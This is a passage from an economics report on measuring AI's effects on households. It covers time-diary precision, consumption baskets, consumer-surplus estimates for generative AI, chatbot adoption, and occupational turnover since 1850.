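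The twentyfold figure for government services should be read with caution because the baseline is tiny. In 2003, the average time Americans spent on government services rounded to 0.00 hours a day. Part of the gap may also come from how activities are classified. ATUS counts filling out paperwork as household management, while Gemini might classify a conversation about a visa form under government services. Coyle, who advised on the study, cites Annie Lowrey's estimate that Americans spend six working days a year on government bureaucracy. With eight-hour working days, that averages about 8 minutes a day over the year, far more than the time ATUS records under government services. The sample period also included the 15 April deadline for US tax returns, and paying taxes, fines and fees was among the most common subjects in this category.

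The study also covers only one company's users during two weeks, and its automated labels are less reliable for detailed activities than for broad ones. Iscenko and colleagues omitted business products such as Google Workspace, for which Google keeps no usage logs, according to Axios. The 86% share would probably be lower if the data included them. The study also found at least some conversations about activities that make up 98% of Americans' waking time, but AI may have had no effect on most of that time.

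Above all, a share of conversations doesn't measure hours saved. One conversation might replace an afternoon of paperwork, while another might add ten minutes of chat about a film. Shares also add up to 100%, so education's share could fall even if students used AI more. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a user achieved anything or saved any time.

### Could the survey detect half an hour a week?

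Iscenko and colleagues nevertheless estimate that if AI saved the average American 30 minutes of household work a week, the gain could be worth about $100 billion a year. That would be a 2.8% reduction in the 17.8 hours a week Americans spend on average on cooking, shopping, housework, childcare and similar work.

Their detailed figures give a somewhat lower total of $83 billion. They value an hour of household work at $12.02, so 30 minutes a week comes to 26 hours, or $313, per person each year, and their other scenarios imply a population of about 266 million adults. Reaching $100 billion would take a wage of about $14.50, which is plausible because they did not adjust the $12.02 for the previous five years of inflation.

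The 30-minute figure is an assumption. Iscenko and colleagues found very little research on how much time AI saves at home, so they considered savings of 0.5% to 5% of household work, worth $15 billion to $149 billion. A single wage is also a crude measure of what AI help is worth. Many personal tasks have no market wage, so *LifeVal* (2026) supplemented time-use data with a survey that asked 3,837 people what they would be willing to pay.

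The 30 minutes, if real, would amount to 4.3 minutes a day. Whether ATUS could detect that depends on its standard error, the typical distance between a survey estimate and the true average. In 2017 the standard error for household activities was 1.7% of the estimate, which would be 2.0 minutes on the 2025 average of 119 minutes a day. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, and it is √2 times as large for the difference between two years as for a single year. The bureau usually applies a 90% standard, which counts a change as real if it exceeds 1.645 times its standard error.

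| Diaries per year | Standard error for one year | Smallest detectable change between two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20,720 (2003) | 1.4 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| About 10,000 (2017) | 2.0 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
| About 6,100 (2025) | 2.6 minutes | 6.0 minutes |

A comparison of two years at the 2025 sample size would therefore detect a saving of 4.3 minutes only about one time in three. For an 80% chance, the survey would need about 28,000 diaries a year, or researchers would have to pool nearly five years of data from before the change and compare them with nearly five years from after it. Over that period, other causes could change household work too. The calculation also overstates the survey's chance of detecting the saving, because the survey's household activities exclude the shopping and childcare that Iscenko and colleagues include.

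The survey is more likely to detect the savings if they are concentrated in one category. Americans spend about 10 minutes a day on household management, which includes paying bills and planning. They spend a similar amount of time on telephone calls, mail and email, and the bureau's error estimates for that category suggest that a change of about 1.4 minutes would be detectable. If all 4.3 minutes came out of household management, the survey should show it clearly. However, the time Americans spent on household management rose by about 2 minutes between 2003 and 2025.

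The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) has become less precise as fewer people have taken part. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Corrections to ATUS estimates* reports a 2003 sample of 20,720. The response rate fell from about 45% in 2016–18 to 32.4% in 2024, according to the CDC's *BRFSS 2024 Summary Data Quality Report*. A government shutdown then stopped interviews, so the survey has no diaries for 30 September to 11 November 2025.

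A transformative change would be much easier to detect. Iscenko and colleagues cite a forecast by Hertog and colleagues (2023) that automation, including robots, could save 50–60% of the time people spend on unpaid domestic work. Half of the 17.8 hours a week spent on this work is 76 minutes a day, more than twelve times the smallest detectable change. ATUS is precise enough to confirm a change of that size, though not to give early warning of it.

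### Where saved time goes

Researchers have better evidence about time saved at work. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming regularly survey Americans about generative AI. In November 2024, workers who used it reported saving an average of 5.4% of their working hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who did not use AI, the saving was 1.4% of hours, and it rose to 1.6% by August 2025.

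These time savings are based on workers' own estimates of how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, which they cannot observe directly. If every saved minute became free time, a saving of 1.6% would reduce average paid work by about 3 minutes a day. The American Time Use Survey (ATUS) could detect only a change of about 9.5 minutes a day or more.

Most of the time that AI saves workers probably doesn't become free time. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and linked their answers to official records of hours and pay. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on recorded hours or earnings and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Most users said they spent the saved time on other work.

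In some jobs, AI may lengthen the working day. In *AI and the Extended Workday* (2025), Wei Jiang and colleagues used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. They attribute this partly to AI making each hour of work more productive, which gives workers and employers a reason to add hours. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, but it still gives forecasters a reason not to assume that useful AI will reduce working hours.

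At home, people seem more likely to spend the time AI saves them on leisure. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses the browsing records of American households to compare people's online activities as they adopted ChatGPT. It estimates that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient for adopters, so a task that used to take an hour would take between 22 and 34 minutes. The households spent the freed time on leisure. The estimate relies on a model of how people divide their time, and it covers only tasks done in a browser. Someone who used AI to plan a meal but took just as long to cook it would save little time overall.

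A worker who finishes a report early usually still has to stay until the end of the day, but someone paying household bills can stop when they are done. This would explain the difference between the Danish and browsing studies. If this explanation is right, AI's effects at home should appear in ATUS as more leisure and less household production. At work, AI could change what people do all day while the diary still shows eight hours of work, because ATUS does not divide paid work into tasks.

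### Better instruments

The simplest improvement would be to collect more diaries, but falling response rates make that expensive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics is exploring an online diary, according to its *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey*. People might report their days differently online than to an interviewer, so a change of method could look like a change in behaviour. The bureau would need to run both versions side by side for a while.

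A panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly, would remove some of the random differences between samples. If the correlation between people's diaries in one year and the next is ρ, the error in the estimated change is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). One day is a poor guide to a person's habits, so ρ might be only 0.3, and the error would fall by just 16%. Diaries that covered a whole week would be more consistent from year to year, but they would take respondents more effort. When the bureau asked people in 2004 why they had refused to take part in ATUS, the most common reason was that they were tired of answering questions for the employment survey from which ATUS draws its sample.

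Device logs don't require people to remember or record what they did, and they can cover months at a time. However, a phone's location can show that someone is at home but not whether they are cooking or asleep. *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses* (2026) used ATUS as the reference for correcting such data, so researchers may still need good diaries to get good logs. Logs also tend to come from unrepresentative groups. In the Toronto trial reported in *Deriving Weeklong Activity-Travel Dairy from Google Location History* (2023), people aged 65 and over made up 7.6% of participants but 20.5% of the population.

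Privacy is a more serious problem for logs than for diaries. ATUS respondents can decline to describe anything they consider too personal, and interviewers don't ask where they were while washing or sleeping. A continuous record of someone's location can reveal visits to a clinic or place of worship even after the researcher removes the person's name. AI conversations can be just as revealing, since many concern health, law or money. Google's filters and its ten-user minimum reduce that risk, but they also prevent outside researchers from linking a conversation to the same person's diary, a link they would need to measure time saved.

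The most direct approach would be to ask about AI in the diary interview. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Federal Reserve first asked about generative AI at work in its October 2025 household survey, and a quarter of workers said they used it. ATUS interviewers could ask whether people used AI for cooking, homework or paperwork. Coyle and Poquiz have suggested that employment surveys record workers' tasks, the time each takes and the technology they use, and that statisticians check the answers against time diaries.

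ATUS has had trouble collecting this kind of detail. Except for childcare, interviewers ask only about the main activity at any moment, so the survey misses much of the time people spend on activities such as listening to music. The bureau considered asking "Were you doing anything else?" after every activity, but concluded that the question would tire respondents and that people could not say how long their secondary activities had lasted. Asking about AI after every activity would probably cause similar problems, especially when people use it for a few seconds at a time or don't realise that a product contains it.

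A few questions at the end of the interview would be more practical. The interviewer could pick two or three activities from the diary and ask whether AI had helped with each and, if so, whether the person had done it faster, done it better or done something they would otherwise have skipped. The last two answers would show rising standards of the kind Cowan described, which a count of minutes misses.

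## Measuring change in what households buy and use

A time diary can show that someone spent an hour on paperwork, but not what they used to do it. Records of spending and ownership provide some of that information. If a family buys a robot vacuum or stops paying an accountant, its budget changes, and US officials have studied household budgets for over a century. This evidence is limited because a product can change people's lives without costing them much.

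### How statisticians describe a basket

A consumption basket lists the goods and services a household uses, with the share of spending on each. The United States measures it with two surveys. In one, households tell an interviewer what they spent over several months. In the other, they keep a diary of their purchases, which records small items that people forget. The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes each category from whichever survey measures it better. In 2024, the interviews supplied 80.2% of recorded spending and the diaries 19.8%.

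The average household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026). Housing took 33.9% of this, transport 16.5% and food 13.0%. Year-to-year changes are hard to interpret. Spending on entertainment rose by 13.2% between 2024 and 2025, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. A group of vehicle expenses rose by 13.3%, partly because the bureau began taking one component from the survey's spending diaries instead of its interviews.

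The bureau also uses these surveys to set each item's weight in the consumer price index, which is its share of spending on the basket. The weights cover hundreds of items and go back decades, so they are convenient for long comparisons. But they lag behind actual spending, and the 2026 weights use data from 2024. Between updates, the bureau holds quantities fixed, so the shares change only with prices. Petrol prices rose by 37% in the year to October 2026, so petrol's weight went up even if people drove less.

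Both sources describe an average that gives more weight to richer households. The highest-earning fifth of households spend 4.2 times as much as the lowest-earning fifth, so their purchases count proportionally more in the total. A change that affected only poor households might barely show up in the average.

### Forty years of change in the American basket

The dissimilarity index can measure change in spending as well as in time use. The table below compares weights for December 1986, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CPI Detailed Report* (1987), with those for September 2026, from the bureau's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). Statisticians redrew many categories between those dates, so the table uses seven broad groups that match reasonably well.

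| Group | 1986 | 2026 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 27.8% | 35.2% | +7.4 |
| Food and drink | 17.8% | 14.3% | −3.6 |
| Transport | 17.2% | 17.3% | +0.1 |
| Clothing | 5.8% | 2.5% | −3.3 |
| Medical care | 5.4% | 8.2% | +2.8 |
| Household energy | 4.5% | 3.4% | −1.0 |
| Everything else | 21.5% | 19.1% | −2.4 |

The absolute changes add up to 20.6 points, and half of that is 10.3, so D = 0.103. A household with the 1986 basket would have to move about a tenth of its spending to match the 2026 basket. The change averaged 0.26 points a year over a period that included the arrival of the internet and the mobile phone.

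Even this modest figure overstates how much people changed what they bought. Most of the increase in shelter's weight comes from "owners' equivalent rent", an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. Its weight rises when rents rise faster than other prices, even if the owners still live in the same house.

Changes in definition can have equally large effects. When the bureau replaced its 1972–73 spending data with data from 1982–84, it published the December 1986 weights on both bases. *Comparison of the revised and the old CPI* (Schmidt, 1987) sets them side by side. The two baskets differ by 0.064 across the seven main groups, more than half the change over the next forty years. Some of the difference reflected real changes in behaviour, such as buying less petrol after the 1970s oil shocks. But the weight of used cars fell by more than two-thirds, largely because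 the bureau changed how it treated trade-ins. Medical care's weight fell by a fifth, even though the country's total health spending grew, because employers and the government were paying more of the bill.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) warns against using its weights to study spending trends, because the weights also change when its methods improve. Anyone who uses them this way should at least compare the change they find with the change that a new method can cause.

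The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumption shares, selected years, 1935–2013* allows a longer comparison, again with seven groups. The surveys behind it did not all cover the same kinds of household, and its shares are not strictly comparable with price-index weights, so the figures give only a rough baseline.

| Period | Dissimilarity index | Average pace per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1941–1944 | 0.102 | 3.4 points |
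| 1941–1950 | 0.024 | 0.3 points |
| 1950–2013 | 0.242 | 0.4 points |
| 1986–2026 | 0.103 | 0.3 points |

The American consumption basket changed as much in three years of war as it did in the forty years after 1986. Carmakers switched to military production and the government rationed petrol, so transport's share of spending fell from 12.0% to 6.3%. By 1950 the basket looked much as it had in 1941. Shortages can therefore change spending rapidly, and the change can reverse. If AI has caused a lasting change, the new pattern should persist after any temporary shortages end.

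### New goods and how far they spread

Another way to measure turnover is to add up the spending on things that hardly anyone bought at the earlier date. In 2026, mobile phone service made up 1.4% of the basket, internet service 0.9%, phones and similar devices 0.4%, and computers 0.3%. Few or no households paid for any of these in 1986. Together they came to 3.0%, only a little more than car insurance at 2.5%. The same calculation works in reverse for goods that are disappearing. Home telephone service, which nearly every household once had, was down to 0.12%.

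The measured change depends on how purchases are categorized. Cars from 1986 and 2026 belong to the same category because they serve the same purpose, though they are otherwise very different. Suppose self-driving taxis became so cheap that half of all households gave up their cars. Vehicles, fuel, insurance and repairs make up about 15% of the basket, so more than 7% of spending might move to taxi fares. A detailed index would show a change almost as large as that of the previous forty years, but the seven-group index would show no change because taxi fares also count as transport.

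Measuring ownership avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on what a device cost. Researchers can track the share of homes that have one, as with plumbing and refrigerators. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 35% of US adults had a smart speaker in February 2026, 18% a doorbell that used AI, 13% a robot vacuum and 11% a thermostat that used AI.

The robot vacuum is the only one of these that does a household chore. It has been on sale since the early 2000s, and 92% of adults have a vacuum of some kind, so about six in seven vacuum owners still push one themselves. Robot vacuum ownership is a useful indicator because it would have to rise far faster than it has so far if household robots improved enough to change daily life.

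### What food spending reveals about income

Economists can also use spending shares to test whether official figures understate how much richer people have become. In 1857 the German statistician Ernst Engel observed that poorer families spend a larger share of their budgets on food. An Engel curve plots that share against income. Food made up 42.5% of American household spending in 1901 and 13.1% in 2002–03, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Spending on food*.

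Two papers published in 2001, Bruce Hamilton's *Using Engel's Law to Estimate CPI Bias* and Dora Costa's *Estimating Real Income in the United States from 1888 to 1994*, turned this regularity into a test of the price index. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Compare households in the same year to find how food's share falls as income rises. In simplified form, w = a + b ln(Y/P), where w is food's share, Y is income, P is the price index and b is negative. The full equation also allows for the relative price of food and for differences between households.
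2. Use the equation to predict food's share in a later year from measured real income.
3. If the actual share is lower than predicted, assume that people are richer than the figures show. The size of the error in log real income is d/b, where d is the unexplained change in the share.

Suppose b is −0.1 and food's share falls over ten years by 2 percentage points more than predicted. The error is −0.02/−0.1, or 0.2, so real income has grown by about 22% more than the statistics show, or roughly 2% a year.

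Hamilton studied American families from 1974 to 1991 and estimated that the price index overstated inflation by roughly 2.5–3% a year until 1981, and by about 1% a year after that. Costa used older surveys to go back much further, and checked food spending against recreation, whose share of spending rises as people get richer.

| Period | Yearly overstatement of inflation (Costa) |
|---|---|
| 1888–1919 | −0.1% |
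| 1919–1935 | 0.7% |
| 1960s | 0.4% |
| 1972–1982 | 2.7% |
| 1982–1994 | 0.6% |

Costa's figure for 1919–1935 supports Gordon's suspicion that official statistics missed some of the gains from cars and electricity, but her figure for 1888–1919 does not, even though city homes were getting running water and electric light during those decades. The large error in the 1970s also had a cause unrelated to new products. Until 1983, the index counted house prices and mortgage interest as living costs, and both rose steeply. The method estimates the total error but cannot identify its source.

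It also assumes that nothing else shifts the curve. Household size, tastes and the quality of food must either stay the same or appear in the equation. Schmidt attributes part of the fall in food's weight in the 1980s to a 7% drop in average household size. Food's share was 13.1% in 2002–03 and still 13.0% in 2025, probably because Americans now spend more on the food itself, with restaurants and takeaways accounting for 39% of food spending in 2025. Without an adjustment for this, the shares would imply that Americans had become hardly any richer in over twenty years.

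The method would work best for AI if automation made ordinary purchases better or cheaper in ways that the price index missed. Families would then have more money left over, and food's share of their spending should fall. A free chatbot, by contrast, may be worth a great deal to a family, but it leaves them with the same income and grocery bill, so food's share need not change.

### How little AI costs

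The basket is also a limited measure of AI's effects because AI is cheap. If every American household paid $20 a month for an AI subscription, each would spend $240 a year, or 0.3% of average household spending. Universal adoption would therefore change the basket about as much as one ordinary year does, even though people might use AI every hour.

Savings on the services that AI replaces may be just as hard to see. Tax preparation belongs to a financial services category with a weight of 0.235%. If chatbots eliminated all spending in that category and people spent the money elsewhere, the index would rise by only 0.2 points. Spending shares would change much only if AI affected a large part of the budget, such as housing, cars, medical care or restaurant meals. A nearly unchanged basket is therefore weak evidence that AI has changed little, though a large and lasting change would be hard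 to dismiss.

### Asking what people would accept to give it up

Economists can estimate the value of a free service by offering people money to stop using it. Someone who turns down $50 to give up a search engine for a month values it at more than $50. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018) developed this approach for digital goods in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*. In some of their experiments, they actually paid participants who gave up the service. The median Facebook user wanted about $48 to go without it for a month.

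These valuations feed into GDP-B, an expanded measure of growth in which the B stands for "benefits". Brynjolfsson (2025) outlines the method, which adds a term for what new and free goods contribute to welfare. It treats a good that doesn't yet exist as if it had a price just high enough that nobody would buy it. When the good arrives free, its price has in effect fallen from that level to zero, and people's gain from the fall can be added to growth.

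Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the approach to generative AI and estimated that it gave Americans $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. The companies selling it earned only about $7 billion in US revenue, according to the article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). They multiplied 82.3 million users by an average of $98 a month and by 12 months, according to slides by Collis. About 44% of users would have given up every generative AI tool for a month for $1, while 12% would have refused $400.

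*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) describes larger surveys that followed in July 2025 and March 2026. Each respondent was offered one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random, to give up all AI tools for a month starting the next morning. The team fitted a curve showing how the share of people who refused fell as the offer rose. The area under the curve gives the average value of a month's access, and the amount that half of people would refuse gives the median.

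| Estimate | Average value per user per month | Users | Consumer surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | 82 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 99 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | Slightly lower | – | $183 billion |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the latest figure and tracks the estimate over time. Most of the growth up to March 2026 came from higher valuations. Valuations then slipped, and the rest of the growth came from new users. People who used AI regularly valued it far more than people who rarely used it. Valuations did not differ significantly by which company's chatbot people used, and they varied little with income.

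The main reason for caution is that the median in March 2026 was only about $11, a tenth of the average. A curve fitted to those two numbers suggests that roughly two-thirds of the average comes from valuations above $100, where there are fewer people and more guesswork. *what ai is actually worth*, a personal blog post by stevenc81, points out that using the median would cut the total from $172 billion to about $16 billion. The average is the right figure for a total, since a few people can gain a great deal, but the objection shows how much the headline figure depends on a minority of answers. The true total could also be higher, because the calculation ignores any value above $500, and 12% of respondents refused even $500.

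The questions were also hypothetical, unlike the experiments in which people gave something up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this may bias the level of the estimates, but argue that the trend would still be reliable if each survey had a similar bias. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for work, so some of the value they reported may already be counted in GDP through what they produced. People may also need a tool only because everyone else has it. A student might demand $200 to give up AI while her classmates kept it, yet be no worse off if the whole class stopped.

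Even the highest estimate, $183 billion, is small for a transformation, at between 0.5% and 0.6% of US GDP. It rose by $67 billion in a year, so counting it in GDP would have added about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, far too little to make ordinary growth explosive.

### Who uses AI at home

In February 2026, 49% of American adults said they used AI chatbots at least sometimes, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one. The change in wording probably understates the increase, because someone who tried a chatbot once and abandoned it would have counted in 2024 but might not have in 2026. Some people also use AI without thinking of it as a chatbot. About 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

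| Age | Had ever used a chatbot, 2024 | Ever use one, 2026 | Use one daily, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% |
| All adults | 33% | 49% | 24% |

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* found that younger and richer households had adopted ChatGPT faster than others, and that the gaps were still widening when its browsing records ended in 2024. The records cover home computers but not phones, which may be the main way some poorer households get online. In Pew's later figures, people aged 30–49 have almost caught up with those under 30, but the gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 43 percentage points in both surveys.

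Adoption may also slow. Of those who did not use chatbots, 67% said they were unlikely to start within a year, and 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason. If only the 20% who said they were at least somewhat likely to start did so, about 59% of adults would be users.

Trying a chatbot is a much weaker sign of change than depending on one. About half of the chatbot users in Pew's survey used one every day, and 31% used one less than several times a week. Paying for AI suggests stronger commitment than using it for free. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a quarter of users had access to a paid subscription, though people who answer online surveys may be keener on technology than most.

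Replacing a paid service with AI would be stronger evidence still, but it is much harder to measure. Pew found that 20% of adults used chatbots for medical advice. Some may have skipped a doctor's appointment, others may have made one they would otherwise have put off, and many may have done neither. Google's ATLAS study likewise shows what people ask about but not what they stop buying. In the browsing study, adopters spent less time on search engines and news sites, but many of these were already free. Statisticians could learn more by asking households in a spending survey whether they use AI, then comparing how much adopters and similar non-adopters spend on tutors, accountants and lawyers.

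Personal agents could make such replacement more common, because they can carry out a task, not just give advice about it. Meta launched one called Muse in 2026. On 21 October, Mark Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). That is roughly one person in forty. On 2 December, OpenAI opened its own agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. According to Fortune, Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects.

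The share of household purchases that an AI agent makes without step-by-step instructions would be a better indicator than the number of accounts, since setting up an account shows only that someone has tried the product. A family that let software choose its groceries, insurance and holidays would be living differently even if it bought the same things as before.

### Dearer phones and computers

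AI is already affecting some purchases for the worse. Data centres need large quantities of memory chips, which phones and computers also need. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and firm orders for AI now take about half of available memory capacity. It expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29% in 2026, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026 and to fall again in 2027.

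Spending shares could make a price rise look like an improvement. If households buy 14% fewer phones at prices 29% higher, they spend 1.29 × 0.86 = 1.11 times as much on phones. Phones would then take up a larger share of spending, just as they would if people wanted them more. Analysts need to look at prices and quantities separately to see that households are spending more and getting fewer phones.

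Phones and similar devices make up only 0.4% of the US consumer price index, so a 29% increase in their prices would raise the index by about 0.1%. IDC's average rises both when a given phone costs more and when cheap models disappear from the shops.

The shortage of cheap models may matter more to daily life. IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Some buyers will pay more and others will keep an old phone longer. For a family buying its first smartphone, the shortage could delay access to the internet and to AI services that are free to anyone with a device.

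## Measuring turnover in occupations

Time diaries record how long people work but not what they do at work. Job titles give some of that information, and US census records of them go back to 1850. Researchers can count the workers in each occupation at two dates to measure how much the mix of jobs has changed. This change is occupational turnover, which some economists call "churn".

### How researchers calculate it

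An occupation's share is its fraction of all workers. If sᵢ is occupation i's share at the first date and tᵢ is its share at the second, turnover is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ |tᵢ − sᵢ|. Half of that sum is D, the same dissimilarity index that measures change in time use and spending.

| Occupation | Share at first date | Share at second date | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
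| Farming | 40% | 30% | −10 |
| Factory work | 35% | 33% | −2 |
| Office work | 25% | 37% | +12 |

The absolute changes add up to 24 points, so D = 0.12. Turning the first mix into the second would mean moving 12% of workers to a different occupation.

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) do not halve the sum in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, so their measure can run from 0 to 2 and would be 0.24 for this example. The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, uses a dissimilarity index, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*.

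*False Alarmism* (Atkinson and Wu, 2017) uses a third formula. It adds up the gaps between the number of jobs each occupation has and the number it would have if it had grown as fast as total employment, then divides by the number of jobs at the start. If the economy above grew from 100 jobs to 120, farming would have had 48 jobs at the average rate but actually has 36, a gap of 12. The gaps for factory and office work are 2.4 and 14.4, so the total is 28.8, or 28.8% of the original 100 jobs. That equals the unhalved sum multiplied by the growth in total employment (24% × 1.2). The same change can appear as 12%, 24% or 28.8%, depending on the formula.

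### From farms to offices

Deming, Ong and Summers wanted to know whether the American job market was changing unusually fast. They combined census records from 1880 to 2000 with later government surveys, and sorted workers aged 18 to 64 into 20 broad groups.

In 1880, more than 40% of American workers were farmers or farm labourers. That share fell by about 4 percentage points per decade, to roughly 3% in 1970. In England, agriculture's share fell by only about 2 points per decade between 1801 and 1841. Blue-collar jobs, such as factory work and construction, made up about 40% of American employment from 1880 until 1960, then fell to 20% by 2010. Professional jobs, including managers, teachers and doctors, grew from less than 10% in 1880 to about 45% in 2024.

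Turnover was highest from 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, transport's share fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways, and office work grew quickly. Turnover was lowest from 1990 to 2017, even though the web and the smartphone spread during those years. Anxiety about automation was also high in that period. In a widely cited estimate, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne suggested that computers could replace nearly half of US jobs. The drop in turnover fits Gordon's view that American life changed more before 1970 than after it.

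Deming and colleagues then describe four recent shifts that may mark the end of the calm:

- Employment used to grow at both the top and the bottom of the pay scale. Between 2016 and 2022, low-paid and middle-paid jobs each lost about 2 points of employment, and high-paid jobs gained slightly more than 4.
- Low-paid service jobs, such as cleaning and food preparation, stopped growing in the early 2010s.
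- Jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024.
- Retail sales jobs fell from 7.5% of employment in 2013 to 5.7% in 2023, a loss of 850,000 jobs.

The link to AI is most direct in retail. Online shops had used predictive AI since at least the mid-2010s to recommend products, set prices and stock warehouses, and they took business from physical shops while new work appeared elsewhere in the industry. The number of delivery drivers grew by 29% over the decade, twice as fast as total employment, and the number of people stocking shelves and filling orders rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million. Deming and colleagues attribute the stall in service jobs mainly to rising wages, not technology.

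Whether occupational turnover still looks low depends on the last year included. Turnover was lower from 2010 to 2019 than in almost any decade since the 1880s, but from 2010 to 2022 it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. The pandemic accounts for an unknown part of the difference, and the longer period also gave the mix of jobs three more years to change.

### The longer series from 1850

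Robert Atkinson and John Wu of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, extended the record back to 1850. They calculated turnover with two lists of occupations, one based on the 1950 census categories and the other on the 2010 categories.

| Period | Turnover with the 1950 list | Turnover with the 2010 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1860 | 60% | – |
| 1880–1900 | 22% | – |
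| 1960–1970 | Above 25% | 46% |
| 1980s and 1990s | About 20% per decade | – |
| 2000–2010 | 14% | 18% |
| 2010–2015 | 6% | 10% |

Population growth inflates the early figures. The American labour force grew by more than 40% in every decade of the nineteenth century, and Atkinson and Wu's formula multiplies turnover by that growth. Dividing the 1850s figure of 60% by 1.4 and halving the result gives a D of about 0.21, and the true value is lower because growth exceeded 40%.

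Atkinson and Wu also find that turnover was unusually low in the early twenty-first century. The two studies disagree about 1880–1900, which Deming and colleagues rank above every decade of the computer age, whereas Atkinson and Wu's 22% is close to their figures for the 1980s and 1990s. Neither study has usable figures for 1890, so both treat those twenty years as a single period, and the yearly pace was about half what a comparison with single decades suggests.

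Atkinson and Wu concluded that fears of technological disruption were exaggerated and that the United States had too little turnover. Their data, which end in 2015, are good evidence that the job market was calm before generative AI but do not cover what came afterwards.

### Problems with lists of occupations

Statisticians revise their lists of occupations, and a revision can look like a change in the economy. The number of decorators and window dressers in the US data grew for at least 70 years up to 1960, then fell to zero in 1970, apparently because of recoding. The same records show 3,765 college presidents and deans in 1930, none in 1940 and 5,728 in 1950. Atkinson and Wu corrected such cases by hand. If they had missed a revision that moved an occupation with 1% of workers to another code, D would have risen by 0.01 without anyone changing jobs.

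Broad occupational categories hide changes within them. In the 1850s, the number of American farm owners and tenants fell by 44% relative to total employment, while the number of hired farm labourers rose by 159%. Deming and colleagues count both groups as farm workers, so a shift from owning a farm to working on someone else's would not appear in their index.

A more detailed list makes the index more sensitive to sampling error. Suppose a survey interviews 10,000 workers in each of two years and the job mix stays exactly the same. With 20 occupations of equal size, random differences between the samples produce a D of about 0.025. With 400, they produce a D of about 0.11, nearly as much as the real change in the three-occupation example. In general, for K occupations of equal size and n workers in each sample, sampling error alone produces a D of about √(K/(πn)). Researchers who want detail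 therefore need census or payroll records rather than ordinary surveys.

Job titles can also stay the same while the work changes. A programmer who used to write code and now spends the day checking code written by an AI system is still a programmer in the statistics. Records of what people ask AI to do at work, like those in Google's ATLAS study, can reveal some of these changes. The statistics can also show a change in occupation when an employer has only started calling an office supervisor a manager. Deming and colleagues think such relabelling explains some of the growth in management jobs.

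A fixed list of occupations is worst at recording new kinds of work. In *New Frontiers* (2024), David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller matched patents to the new job titles that census staff had recorded since 1940. According to a summary by Deming and colleagues, what Autor's team calls automation innovations reduced employment in the occupations they affected, while augmentation innovations made workers more productive, widened the range of things they did and increased employment. Between 1940 and 1980, factory work was highly exposed to automation innovations and shrank, while clerical work was highly exposed to augmentation innovations and grew.

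If researchers sort every worker into the categories of 1950, they have to put jobs invented later into the nearest old category. Someone who moves from an old job to a new one in the same category then adds nothing to measured turnover. Researchers should therefore publish an index of change with a count of workers whose job titles did not exist ten or twenty years earlier. They would need to check that count too, since some new titles describe old work.

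### The job mix since ChatGPT

In October 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale measured how much the occupational mix had changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and compared this with periods of similar length after the arrival of computers and the internet. *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, a Brookings article about the study, reports that the mix had changed only slightly faster than in the earlier periods. The faster pace had begun before ChatGPT's release, so AI was probably not the main cause.

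The Yale team also sorted occupations by "exposure", the share of tasks on which ChatGPT could save a worker significant time. The percentages of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had hardly changed, and unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed occupations. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, the lab's analysis a year later, dated 14 October 2026, found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and changes in the occupational mix had still not clearly followed AI's spread.

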